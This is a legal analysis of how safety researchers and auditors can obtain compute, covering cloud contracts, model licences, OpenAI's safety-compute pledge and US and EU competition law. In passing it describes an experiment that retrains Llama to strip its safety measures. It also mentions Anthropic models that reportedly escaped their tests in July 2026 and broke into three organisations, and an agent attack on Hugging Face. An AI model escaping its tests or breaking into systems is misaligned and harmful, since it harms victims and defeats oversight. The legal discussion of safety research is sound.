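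Suspension threatens this experiment more than termination without cause, because the job would finish before the 30 days' notice ran out. If AWS suspended the account by mistake, the researcher could recover at most the fees paid in the previous twelve months, about $8,000, and nothing for a lost opportunity. AWS could argue for less, since it disclaims liability when its services are unavailable. In the EU, AWS does not apply these limits to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. US customers must take most disputes to private arbitration, although a claim this small might qualify for small claims court. A customer whom AWS terminates for cause also loses the usual 30 days to retrieve data, so the researcher should keep copies of the transcripts elsewhere.

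### Licences for models and chips

The researcher also needs Meta's permission. The acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3 forbids generating malicious code, helping with weapons development, and deliberately removing the model's safety measures. The retraining step is meant to remove those measures. Meta can end the licence for a breach and require the researcher to delete the model. Academics have openly published experiments like this for years, which suggests that Meta tolerates them, but a researcher can't rely on that as permission.

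Choosing another model can avoid the problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has no list of forbidden uses. But a study of R1 won't show how easily Llama's safety training can be removed.

Developers that keep their weights private have similar rules for people who use their models online, and a safe harbour would relax rules of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy banned jailbreaking without its authorisation, and OpenAI's terms banned bypassing its safety measures.

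Chip makers have less control after a sale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that once a company sells a product, it can no longer enforce its patent rights in that item. Nvidia therefore can't use its patents to stop a buyer from running safety tests on a chip, although it could write a restriction into the sales contract and sue the buyer for breaking it. Nvidia also licenses the software its chips need. Its driver licence for GeForce gaming cards allows their use in an office workstation, but since 2017 it has banned most uses in data centres, so an auditor can't lawfully build a cheap cluster there from gaming cards and Nvidia's drivers.

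### How a court treated Parler

In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services* (2021), a customer challenged its cloud provider's decision to cut off service. Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on AWS's machines. Over several weeks, AWS sent it 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. On January 9, 2021, three days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account the next day. Parler sued and asked a federal court in Seattle to order AWS to keep it online during the case.

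Parler argued that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach. The agreement had a 30-day clause, but it also let AWS suspend a customer immediately for a breach, and terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Judge Barbara Rothstein noted that Parler had not denied being in breach, and refused to order AWS to restore service. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent posts. Parler was offline for about five weeks before returning with another host. It dropped the federal case and sued in state court instead.

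The ruling was preliminary, and a safety researcher would be a more sympathetic customer, because the researcher's outputs stay private and the public might benefit from the results. But a court would still start with what the terms let AWS do. US contract law adds a duty of good faith, though courts don't usually let it override an express right to end a contract for any reason. A researcher whose work takes two weeks has effectively lost once a judge refuses an emergency order.

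AWS's current agreement protects customers slightly more than the one Parler signed. A breach now has to be material, and AWS has to be reasonable in finding one. AWS must also generally give a suspended customer 30 days to fix a fixable problem before terminating, but the customer can't run experiments on the account while it is suspended.

### Auditors on leased machines

An outside auditor usually has no contract with the cloud provider. Under AWS's standard terms, a developer may share its private keys only with agents and subcontractors working on its behalf. An auditor hired by the developer probably qualifies, but one appointed by a regulator may not, because that auditor isn't working for the developer. Microsoft likewise licenses its products only for the customer's own use and business purposes, and forbids lending them.

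The developer is also responsible to AWS for whatever it lets the auditor do. If a test looked like an attack, AWS could suspend the developer's account. AWS's and Google's contracts both give third parties no rights, so the auditor couldn't enforce the developer's contract if the provider switched off the machines during the audit.

Testing through the developer's API avoids most of these problems, because the auditor is an ordinary user of the developer's product. They arise when an auditor needs to work directly on the machines, for example to inspect the weights. A large developer can ask for a clause that admits auditors. Meta, for instance, signed its own agreement with CoreWeave, which includes an acceptable use policy as an exhibit.

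### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

Even a frontier developer may get only a short lease. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Early reports described a three-year deal at $1.25 billion a month, or $45 billion in total. Later that month Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the commitment was for 180 days, after which either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. At the reported rate, six months' rent is $7.5 billion. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the compute back if supply became very tight. If the 180 days ran from the announcement, they ended in early November, and either company can now give notice.

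Musk also claimed a right to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* that the press release did not mention this right and that it is unclear whether the contract contains it.

If Musk's post on X is the only place where this right appears, it almost certainly isn't part of the lease, because one side can't add a term to a contract by announcing it. If the lease does contain such a clause, a court might still find it too vague to enforce. The Anthropic models that escaped their tests in July 2026 harmed the three organisations they broke into, but a judge would have little basis for deciding whether they harmed humanity. A clause that let SpaceX decide, acting reasonably, would be more likely to be enforced, because the court could review SpaceX's decision without having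 to define harm to humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide and called this a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

Because SpaceX can already exit in 90 days, the extra right would mainly let it leave three months sooner. But SpaceX controls the machines, so it could switch them off first and leave Anthropic to seek a court order or damages. Any safety audit running on them would stop, even if Anthropic later won.

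### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

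The wording leaves unclear how much compute OpenAI owed. "To date" fixed the total in July 2023, when OpenAI had far less compute than it does now, and "secured" might or might not include chips it had ordered but not received. Suppose the total was 100,000 H100-equivalents. On one reading, the team should have had 20,000 of them for all four years. On another, OpenAI could spread the 20% over the period, giving the team an average of 5,000. Those figures are about 1.1% and 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI could therefore have kept a pledge that sounded like a fifth of its compute while giving the team only around 1%.

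### Could anyone enforce it?

The in-house team would have trouble suing for breach of contract, because a company's public announcement of its plans is usually a statement of intention and not an offer to its staff. A researcher whose own job offer promised a share of the compute would have a better case.

Without such an offer, an employee could try promissory estoppel, a rule that lets courts enforce some promises because someone relied on them. In California, OpenAI's home state, the promise must be clear and unambiguous, the reliance must be reasonable and foreseeable, and the employee must have lost something as a result. Someone who turned down a better-paid job to join the team could show reliance and a loss. Clarity would be the hardest to prove, because the 20% can be calculated in many ways. An employee who won would probably get money, such as the lost pay, rather than the promised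 computing power, because courts are reluctant to supervise how a company runs its research.

Making a promise that a company never intends to keep is a form of fraud. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), California's Supreme Court let a man sue an employer that had persuaded him to leave New York for Los Angeles, allegedly with promises about pay and job security that it knew were false. But a broken promise doesn't by itself prove that the company never meant to keep it. OpenAI's managers may have meant to keep their 2023 promise and changed their minds when other teams wanted the chips.

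Customers face a different obstacle, because many standard contracts exclude promises made outside the contract. Google Cloud's, for example, has customers agree that they haven't relied on any outside statement. A customer could try false advertising law instead. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though the statements weren't about the shoes. Two years later, California voters restricted such suits to people who had lost money or property. A ChatGPT subscriber would therefore have to show that the 20% pledge had persuaded them to pay, which is probably true of few subscribers.

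The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company's public statements without showing that it relied on them or lost money. The statements must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, including in its 2011 case against Facebook. A broken compute pledge would be harder to challenge, because most people don't choose a chatbot by how its maker divides up its chips, and a plan that a company later abandons wasn't necessarily false at the start. The FTC could much more easily challenge a company that falsely said it was currently using 20% of its computing power for safety.

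In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This advice is sensible and applies to the White House accord as much as to a blog post, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague or not to make them.

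Regulators have more leverage when a company needs something from them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI before it restructured in 2025. A similar agreement could commit a company to provide a fixed amount of compute for safety work and name an official who can enforce it.

### What it would take to check a pledge

Anyone enforcing a pledge would need to know how much compute went to safety, and out of what total. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The method is meant to verify that companies are slowing AI development by moving compute away from work that makes models more capable, but the same measurements could be used to check a safety pledge.

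The company logs every job's chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. It converts the usage into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity was idle. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories. About every two weeks, the company publishes the totals with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it has classed as not improving capabilities, with bigger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

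Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the data also goes into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The safety share here is at most 4% if only research counts, or up to 8% if the misuse classifiers count too. Dean and Larsen also class any work that improves both capabilities and safety, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, as capabilities work. Their rule makes sense for verifying a slowdown, but a company trying to meet a safety pledge would be tempted to count all of that work as safety, so the pledge would have to define safety work in advance.

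A company could also cheat by mislabelling jobs or running them on outside machines that the log doesn't cover. Dean and Larsen think their basic method couldn't withstand this, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, an audit could catch a company that promised 20% and delivered 5%, but couldn't confirm that a company had delivered 4%.

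The in-house team's request is even smaller, at about 0.5% of OpenAI's compute. For a claim that small, individual log entries are more useful than the published totals, because each research job has a named owner and an auditor can add up the team's jobs.

Publishing figures regularly would also make a pledge easier to enforce. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish them where misreporting has consequences, first in the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and later through financial disclosures or direct regulation. A false figure for the past two weeks is a misstatement of fact, which is easier to challenge in court than a change of plan. For its 2023 pledge, OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had secured by that July or how much the Superalignment team later used.

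## Does US antitrust law ever force a supplier to sell compute?

US antitrust law rarely forces a supplier to sell compute. A court can make a monopolist supply a competitor it was trying to drive out, but most auditors and academics don't compete with the companies that refuse them.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, makes it illegal to monopolise a market or attempt to. Having a monopoly and charging a monopoly price are both lawful. To prove monopolisation, a plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it gained or kept this power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. An attempt requires an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. Refusing to supply someone can break this law, but the Supreme Court has seldom ruled that a refusal did.

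### Power lines, ski passes and telephone orders

Otter Tail sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Some towns wanted to run their own local systems, which would have made them its competitors. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers to them over its transmission lines, although it carried power for other customers. In *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that these refusals violated section 2.

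In *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint pass with Highlands, which owned the fourth. The larger company demanded a bigger share of the revenue and then cancelled the pass. Highlands offered to buy the larger company's lift tickets at full retail price to assemble its own pass, but the larger company refused. Highlands' share of the local market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The Court upheld a jury verdict for Highlands, because a company that turns away full-price customers may well be giving up money now to weaken a competitor later.

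The Court was much less receptive in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon, New York's established local telephone company, to share parts of its network with competitors. Verizon left many of their orders unfilled, and regulators made it pay about $13 million. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T then brought an antitrust suit over the same failures. The Court rejected the suit, reasoning that Verizon had never chosen to deal with these competitors, so nothing about its motives could be inferred from its reluctance, and that it didn't sell the network parts to the public. The Court also said *Aspen* was "at or near the outer boundary" of what section 2 forbids.

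In *FTC v. Facebook* (2021), a federal trial judge drew a three-part test from these cases, as Slawson explains in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*:

1. The monopolist previously dealt with the competitor, voluntarily and presumably at a profit.
2. It still sells the product to other customers in a similar position.
3. It gave up short-term profit to achieve an anticompetitive end.

The FTC accused Facebook of cutting off competing apps from its platform. The claim failed because Facebook was free to refuse apps it had never dealt with, and because its other refusals were years old when the FTC sued. The judge also read the profit requirement strictly, so that wanting to hold back a competitor isn't enough if the company had any other conceivable reason to refuse.

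Some courts are less strict. In *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, revived a suit by an advertising company that Comcast had shut out of its systems for placing cable television ads. Comcast gave business reasons for shutting the company out, but the court held that those reasons couldn't end the case before the parties had gathered evidence.

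Plaintiffs have also argued that a monopolist must share an asset if it is an essential facility, meaning that competitors can't do without it or duplicate it. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the Seventh Circuit required plaintiffs to prove that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist denied the competitor its use, and that sharing it was feasible. But in *Trinko*, the Supreme Court said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to adopt or reject it. European competition law makes more use of the idea.

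The Court added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a statute already provides access. So if Congress gave auditors a right of access to compute, their antitrust claim to the same machines would probably be weaker.

### Applying the law to the three cases

| | Renting researcher and cloud provider | Outside auditor and developer | In-house team and employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner have monopoly power? | Doubtful; Amazon, the largest, has 26% of the cloud market | Doubtful; several frontier developers compete | Doubtful, for the same reason |
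| Does the person refused compete with the owner? | No | Usually not | No |
| Have they dealt before? | Only if the researcher was already a customer | Only if the developer has allowed an earlier audit | No; the team is part of the company |
| Does the owner sell this to others? | Yes | API credits, yes; direct use of the machines that hold the weights, no | No |
| Did the owner give up profit to hurt a competitor? | No | No | No |

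The renting researcher could try to define a narrower market than cloud computing, such as servers with recent AI chips. But the experiment needs only eight H100s, which many companies rent out. Nvidia is a more plausible monopolist than any cloud provider, but the researcher isn't trying to buy chips from Nvidia.

Developers sell API credits to the public, so an auditor refused credits can at least point to other customers who get them. An auditor who needs to inspect the weights is asking for something more like Verizon's network parts, which Verizon would have had to make available specially.

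The in-house team has no antitrust case. A company isn't refusing to deal with anyone when it divides its own chips among its staff.

### Why depending on a supplier isn't enough

Even if the owner is a monopolist, an auditor or academic has to show that they compete with it in some way. In *Intergraph Corporation v. Intel Corporation* (1999), a customer that depended on a dominant chip maker lost because it could not show this.

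Intergraph made graphics workstations. In 1993 it switched from its own Clipper chips to Intel's. Intel made it a "strategic customer" and gave it technical help and access to unreleased chips. Intergraph later accused other Intel customers of infringing its Clipper patents, and in November 1997 it sued Intel too. Intel withdrew the special benefits but kept selling Intergraph ordinary chips. A trial judge in Alabama ordered Intel to provide technical information, reserve a supply of chips for Intergraph, and deliver 25 sets of samples within eleven days of Intergraph posting a bond.

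The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patent cases, threw out the order. Intel and Intergraph did not compete in microprocessors, where Intel was strong. They may have competed in graphics components, but Intel had no monopoly power there. Intergraph's dependence on Intel did not make the special benefits an essential facility. The court also accepted that a supplier may have a sound business reason to treat a customer less generously after the customer sues it.

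A developer that dropped an auditor after a critical report could similarly argue that, even if it was retaliating, it wasn't protecting a monopoly from a competitor.

The FTC got further against Intel than Intergraph did. In 1998 it brought a case over Intel's treatment of Intergraph and two other companies, arguing that Intel discouraged the development of competing technology by cutting off customers who enforced their patents. Intel settled in 1999 and agreed to stop withholding technical information from customers over patent disputes.

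An auditor would similarly need to explain how the refusal protects a monopoly. For example, if buyers chose AI models partly by their safety ratings, a dominant developer could deny auditors compute to keep buyers from learning that a smaller competitor's model was safer. This theory would be new, and the auditor would need evidence that safety ratings affect buyers' choices.

Private plaintiffs must also show injury to their "business or property" to recover damages, which are tripled. An academic with an unfinished paper may have no such injury. Indirect harm may not be enough either. In *Trinko*, three justices would have dismissed a law firm's case against Verizon without deciding whether Verizon had broken the law, because any harm to the firm came through AT&T, the direct victim.

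### An evaluation firm that competes with its cloud provider

A commercial firm would have a better claim. Suppose it tests AI models for paying customers and has rented 500 chips from a cloud provider for two years. The provider then launches its own testing service and ends the firm's rental with 30 days' notice. The two companies now compete, so *Intergraph* alone would not defeat the claim. The firm can also show that the provider used to rent chips to it and still rents them to others.

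Whether the provider gave up profit depends on what it does with the chips. At $3 per chip-hour, 500 chips earn about $1.08 million in thirty days. If the provider leaves them idle after the firm has offered the full price, the case looks like *Aspen*. If it rents them to someone else the next day at the same price, it has lost nothing. When compute is scarce, another customer is nearly always waiting, so the firm's claim is weakest when it would have the most trouble finding chips elsewhere. The provider might also say that it needed the chips for its own service, or that the firm's tests kept setting off security alarms. Under the strict reading in *Facebook*, either reason could defeat the claim.

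The firm would still have to prove monopoly power, and a provider with a quarter of the cloud market probably doesn't have it. If the firm claims that the provider is using its power in cloud computing to take over AI testing, *Trinko* also requires a dangerous probability that the provider will monopolise testing.

Defining a narrower market might help the evaluation firm. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak had restricted the supply of spare parts to independent firms that competed with its own copier repair service. Although Kodak had plenty of competitors in copiers, the Supreme Court let the case continue because customers who already owned Kodak machines might find it too expensive to switch. The evaluation firm could similarly argue that its customers keep their models on this provider's cloud and can't easily move them for a test. Lower courts have mostly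 limited *Kodak* to suppliers that changed their policy after customers were locked in, so the firm's case would be stronger if the provider used to welcome independent testers.

The provider could also keep the firm as a customer but charge it more. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply a competitor may charge it a high wholesale price, even if the competitor then can't match the company's retail price, as long as that retail price isn't unlawfully low. Shulman wrote in *Refusals to Deal* that *Trinko* and *linkLine* together seemed to cast serious doubt on the older limits on monopolists.

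The provider would take a bigger legal risk if it threatened the firm's customers. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), a newspaper with a monopoly in an Ohio town refused to sell advertising to businesses that also advertised on a nearby radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolise. A dominant cloud provider could face a similar claim if it threatened to cut off chip access for AI developers that hired the independent firm.

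### What if several owners refuse together?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiff must prove an agreement between at least two independent parties, but doesn't have to show that any of them is a monopolist or has dealt with the plaintiff before.

The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it treats joint refusals more strictly than refusals by a single company because they threaten competition more, and because a court can often fix one by ordering the group to admit the outsider on equal terms, without having to work out a market price. It cited two older cases, one about railroads that jointly controlled the terminals and bridges at St. Louis, and the other about the Associated Press, whose rules helped member newspapers keep their local competitors out.

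Suppose three frontier developers agree to stop working with an auditor whose report embarrassed one of them. Otherwise, one of them might have hired the auditor to show customers it had nothing to hide. The agreement removes that competition, and the auditor has lost business, so it can sue. A court probably wouldn't condemn the agreement automatically, since illegal boycotts usually target the group's competitors. It would weigh the harm to competition against the developers' reasons for agreeing.

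The developers could say that the auditor had leaked confidential information, but they would have more trouble arguing that competition over audits is itself unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition was bad for safety.

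The auditor's main difficulty would be proving that the developers had agreed. Even if all three closed its accounts in the same week, each might have decided independently after reading the same alarming report. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff needs facts that suggest an agreement before the case can proceed, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough. The best evidence would be an email from one developer asking the others to join in. Without one, the auditor could look for a meeting shortly before the refusals, identical explanations, or a developer that cancelled an audit it badly needed.

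Companies can have good reasons to warn one another about attackers, but sharing a list of suspicious accounts is much riskier legally if they also agree to refuse service to everyone on it.

An academic could also sue under section 1, but would have to show that the boycott harmed competition in some market, which is difficult for someone who doesn't sell anything.

### Would changing the law help?

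Slawson argues that even AI developers that compete with compute suppliers would find it very hard to win suits against them. Slawson's example is a Microsoft that dominates cloud computing and holds a large stake in OpenAI. If Microsoft cut off every AI developer except OpenAI and left capacity unsold that it could have rented at a profit, the other developers would have an easy case. Microsoft could easily defend itself if it moved the chips to its own AI division and its models improved a lot. The case is difficult if the models barely improve, because Microsoft may have moved the chips either to compete or to deprive its competitors of compute. Under the strict test, any credible claim that Microsoft hoped for better models would protect it.

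Slawson wants Congress to make two changes to the Sherman Act for compute. A refusal to sell could be illegal even if the two companies had never dealt before, and clear and convincing evidence of a predatory motive would be enough even if the supplier might also have had an innocent one. AI companies would also have to disclose their test results and the compute used in training, so that regulators could identify a company devoting large amounts of compute to a model that had stopped improving.

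Other proposals would have regulators treat a compute supplier's minority stake in an AI developer much like a merger, and would limit by statute the length of contracts that exchange compute for exclusive use of a model. If these measures failed, the government could set up its own company to design and make chips. The goal is "compute neutrality", in which suppliers sell to whoever can pay.

These changes would do little for most auditors, because a refusal would still be unlawful only if the supplier had a predatory motive. Neutrality might help the researcher renting compute more, because she can pay. But Slawson defines neutrality as making suppliers maximise the profits of their compute business, and a provider could reasonably decide that an $8,000 rental isn't worth the trouble of an experiment involving malware. Congress would need a different kind of neutrality law to protect customers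 who don't compete with anyone.

In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court gave three reasons for caution about forced sharing. Companies may invest less if they have to share what they build, and their competitors may not build their own. Judges would have to set prices and quantities, which they are poorly equipped to do. Forcing competitors to negotiate may also help them collude.

The worry about investment is serious for compute because data centres are expensive, but an order to rent out 3,000 chip-hours at the normal price would hardly change anyone's building plans. Judges would also find it easier to set a price for cloud servers than for Verizon's network, since providers already publish hourly rates. It would be much harder for them to give an outside auditor time on a developer's own cluster, because they would have to decide how many chips to set aside and whose work to delay. Collusion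 is less of a worry when the auditor and the developer don't compete.

### What federal agencies are investigating

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) studied Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, reported at $13.75 billion, and the investments in Anthropic by Amazon and Google, reported at $8 billion and $2.55 billion. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The report warned that a cloud provider with a stake in one developer might consider limiting other developers' access to compute.

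The companies' internal documents also showed how scarce compute was. One provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips, which encouraged hoarding. In 2023 a provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of capacity but couldn't commit to long contracts. The renting researcher, who wants eight chips for two weeks, is much like those startups. But these documents are evidence of a shortage, which is an ordinary business reason to turn a customer away.

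The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the companies supplied information only up to September 2024. According to Weber and Levesque in *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, supported publishing the report but thought its section on possible harms was too speculative. President Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chair five days after the report came out. Less is public about current inquiries into cloud providers. The press reported in late 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud business.

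The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, covers the company's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it put pressure on chip buyers, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍's Chinese account of the same Reuters story, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. This would be closer to tying, where a seller makes customers buy a second product to get one they need, than to a simple refusal to sell.

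Nvidia licensed technology from the chip startup Groq in a $20 billion deal and hired Groq's top executives. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia arranged the deal this way to avoid a merger review, as Stanciuc reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026). On November 12, 2026, Seyfferth (2026), relaying a report in *Semafor*, described three Justice Department proceedings that might involve Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation. The published accounts don't mention auditors or safety researchers.

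Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could matter more to researchers, because many download openly available models from Hugging Face's site. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.9 billion and expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. Stan reports that officials want to know whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt competitors.

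To block a merger, the Justice Department has to show that the deal may substantially lessen competition, which is easier than proving an unlawful refusal to deal. Companies also often accept conditions to avoid a lawsuit. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open, and a settlement could make that promise enforceable. A researcher who rents chips could then count on being able to download Llama, but would still need to find someone willing to rent them the chips.

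## Do European competition and cloud rules force a supplier to sell compute?

European competition law is more likely than American law to require a company to supply someone, but it offers little help to a researcher who has never been a customer. The researcher usually has to show that the supplier dominates a market or, under German and French rules, that there is no reasonable alternative. In December 2026 the EU put its two largest cloud providers under stricter regulation, which should make it easier for customers to leave but doesn't require the providers to accept anyone.

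### When a dominant company has to supply

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. The EU's courts define dominance as enough economic strength to act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers. Dominance is lawful, but a dominant company has a special responsibility not to distort competition, according to the *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) from the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company gave up profit, a requirement that defeats many American cases.

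The leading case on compulsory supply is *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with less than 4% of daily circulation, wanted to pay for a place in the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, whose papers had about 47%. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set three conditions for ordering access, which the law firm Pinsent Masons lists:

1. The other company can't carry on its business without the infrastructure, because no alternative exists.
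2. The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition in the market where that company operates.
3. The owner has no objective justification for refusing.

*Der Standard* could still reach readers by post and through shops and kiosks. Its publisher also had to show that a second delivery network would make no economic sense even for a company with Mediaprint's circulation, not just that the paper was too small to afford one. Under that test, a researcher can't rely on being unable to afford a data centre, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave have all built their own.

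The outside auditor has a stronger case on the first condition, because an unreleased model exists only on machines its developer controls. But an auditor refused by one developer can still sell audits to others, so the refusal is unlikely to eliminate competition in auditing.

Existing customers have more protection. In *United Brands* (1978), the company behind Chiquita bananas stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had joined an advertising campaign for a competing brand. The Court held that a dominant company can't cut off a long-standing customer who follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. The company may defend its commercial interests, but only in proportion to the threat. A dominant cloud provider that dropped an evaluation firm over one critical report would therefore need a stronger justification in Europe than Intel needed in the American case *Intergraph*.

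### What changed with *Android Auto*

In February 2025 the Court of Justice dropped the indispensability requirement for some digital platforms. The energy company Enel had launched JuicePass, an app that finds and reserves charging stations for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts smartphone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, first saying it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later citing security and limited resources. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and an Italian court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

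Google's refusal to give Enel's JuicePass app access to Android Auto could be an abuse even though the app could plainly survive without it, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a press summary of the ruling. This is because Google had developed the platform for other companies to use as well as for itself, and access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The refusal could harm competition even if Enel and its competitors had kept growing without access. An Italian court would have to decide, on all the facts, whether the refusal had held competition back.

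If no template exists for that kind of app, the owner of such a platform can still refuse when providing one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise it has to build the template within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate fee. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) describes this as a positive obligation on dominant platforms, because the owner may have to create something that doesn't yet exist. A shortage of engineers affects how long the owner may take, but it isn't a ground for refusing.

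### Is a public cloud that kind of platform?

Cloud infrastructure probably counts as built for third parties, since providers build data centres to rent them out. Noerr's *Easier access to non essential digital platforms and other facilities* treats existing third-party access as a sign that the owner built a platform for others, and AWS has many customers. The Court's reasons for relaxing *Bronner* also apply to cloud providers. As Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, letting in one more outsider doesn't fundamentally change the economics of infrastructure that its owner built partly for outsiders.

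*Bronner* still applies in full to a research cluster that a developer built only for its own work. The same developer's API is open to paying customers and looks much more like Android Auto. An auditor asking a dominant developer for API credits would therefore face an easier test than one asking for time on the machines that hold the weights.

The comparison with Android Auto is weak in one respect, because thousands of apps can use a template once Google has built it, whereas a chip rented to one customer is unavailable to others. The Court dealt with scarcity in *BP v Commission* (1978). During the oil crisis of 1973–74, BP had cut deliveries to a Dutch company, ABG, more sharply than deliveries to its regular customers. The Commission called this an abuse, but the Court annulled the decision because ABG was by then only an occasional buyer. A cloud provider short of chips could similarly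 put customers with long contracts ahead of someone who wants eight chips for two weeks.

The researcher renting compute also has no app to make more attractive. Someone who runs an experiment and publishes a paper may not be competing in any market, so it is hard to show that the refusal restricted competition. A company selling safety tests could show that much more easily.

If a court applied *Android Auto* to a dominant cloud provider, the provider would need a better reason than general unease to refuse malware experiments. A model that writes malicious code on a server with no outside connection poses little danger to the provider's other customers, but agents that can reach the internet pose much more, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. By analogy with Google's templates, the provider might have to offer an isolated type of account for such work and could charge for setting it up.

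### Are the big cloud providers dominant?

None of this helps unless the supplier is dominant, and no cloud provider clearly is at current market shares. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), dominance is generally unlikely, though not impossible, below a 40% market share. AWS, the largest provider, has only about 28% of the world market, according to Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026).

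Shares of the European market matter more to a European court. Kirkwood reports that the major US providers together held 65% of that market in 2024. If they divided it in the same proportions as the world market, AWS had about 29%. A court that defined the market more narrowly, for example as servers with recent AI chips, could reach a different conclusion, but specialists like CoreWeave compete hardest there.

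Several companies can also be dominant together. Under the Commission's guidelines, this depends on whether the companies could tacitly agree on terms, check that each was keeping to them, and punish any that didn't, and on whether outsiders could disrupt the arrangement. Cloud providers give large customers steep private discounts, so each would have trouble telling whether the others were keeping to the agreed terms.

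The Commission adopted these guidelines on September 3, 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. The new guidelines bind only the Commission, though national courts and authorities may follow them, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* explains. Divivier, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, says the guidelines can't expand companies' liability, because only the EU's courts can give the final ruling on what Article 102 forbids.

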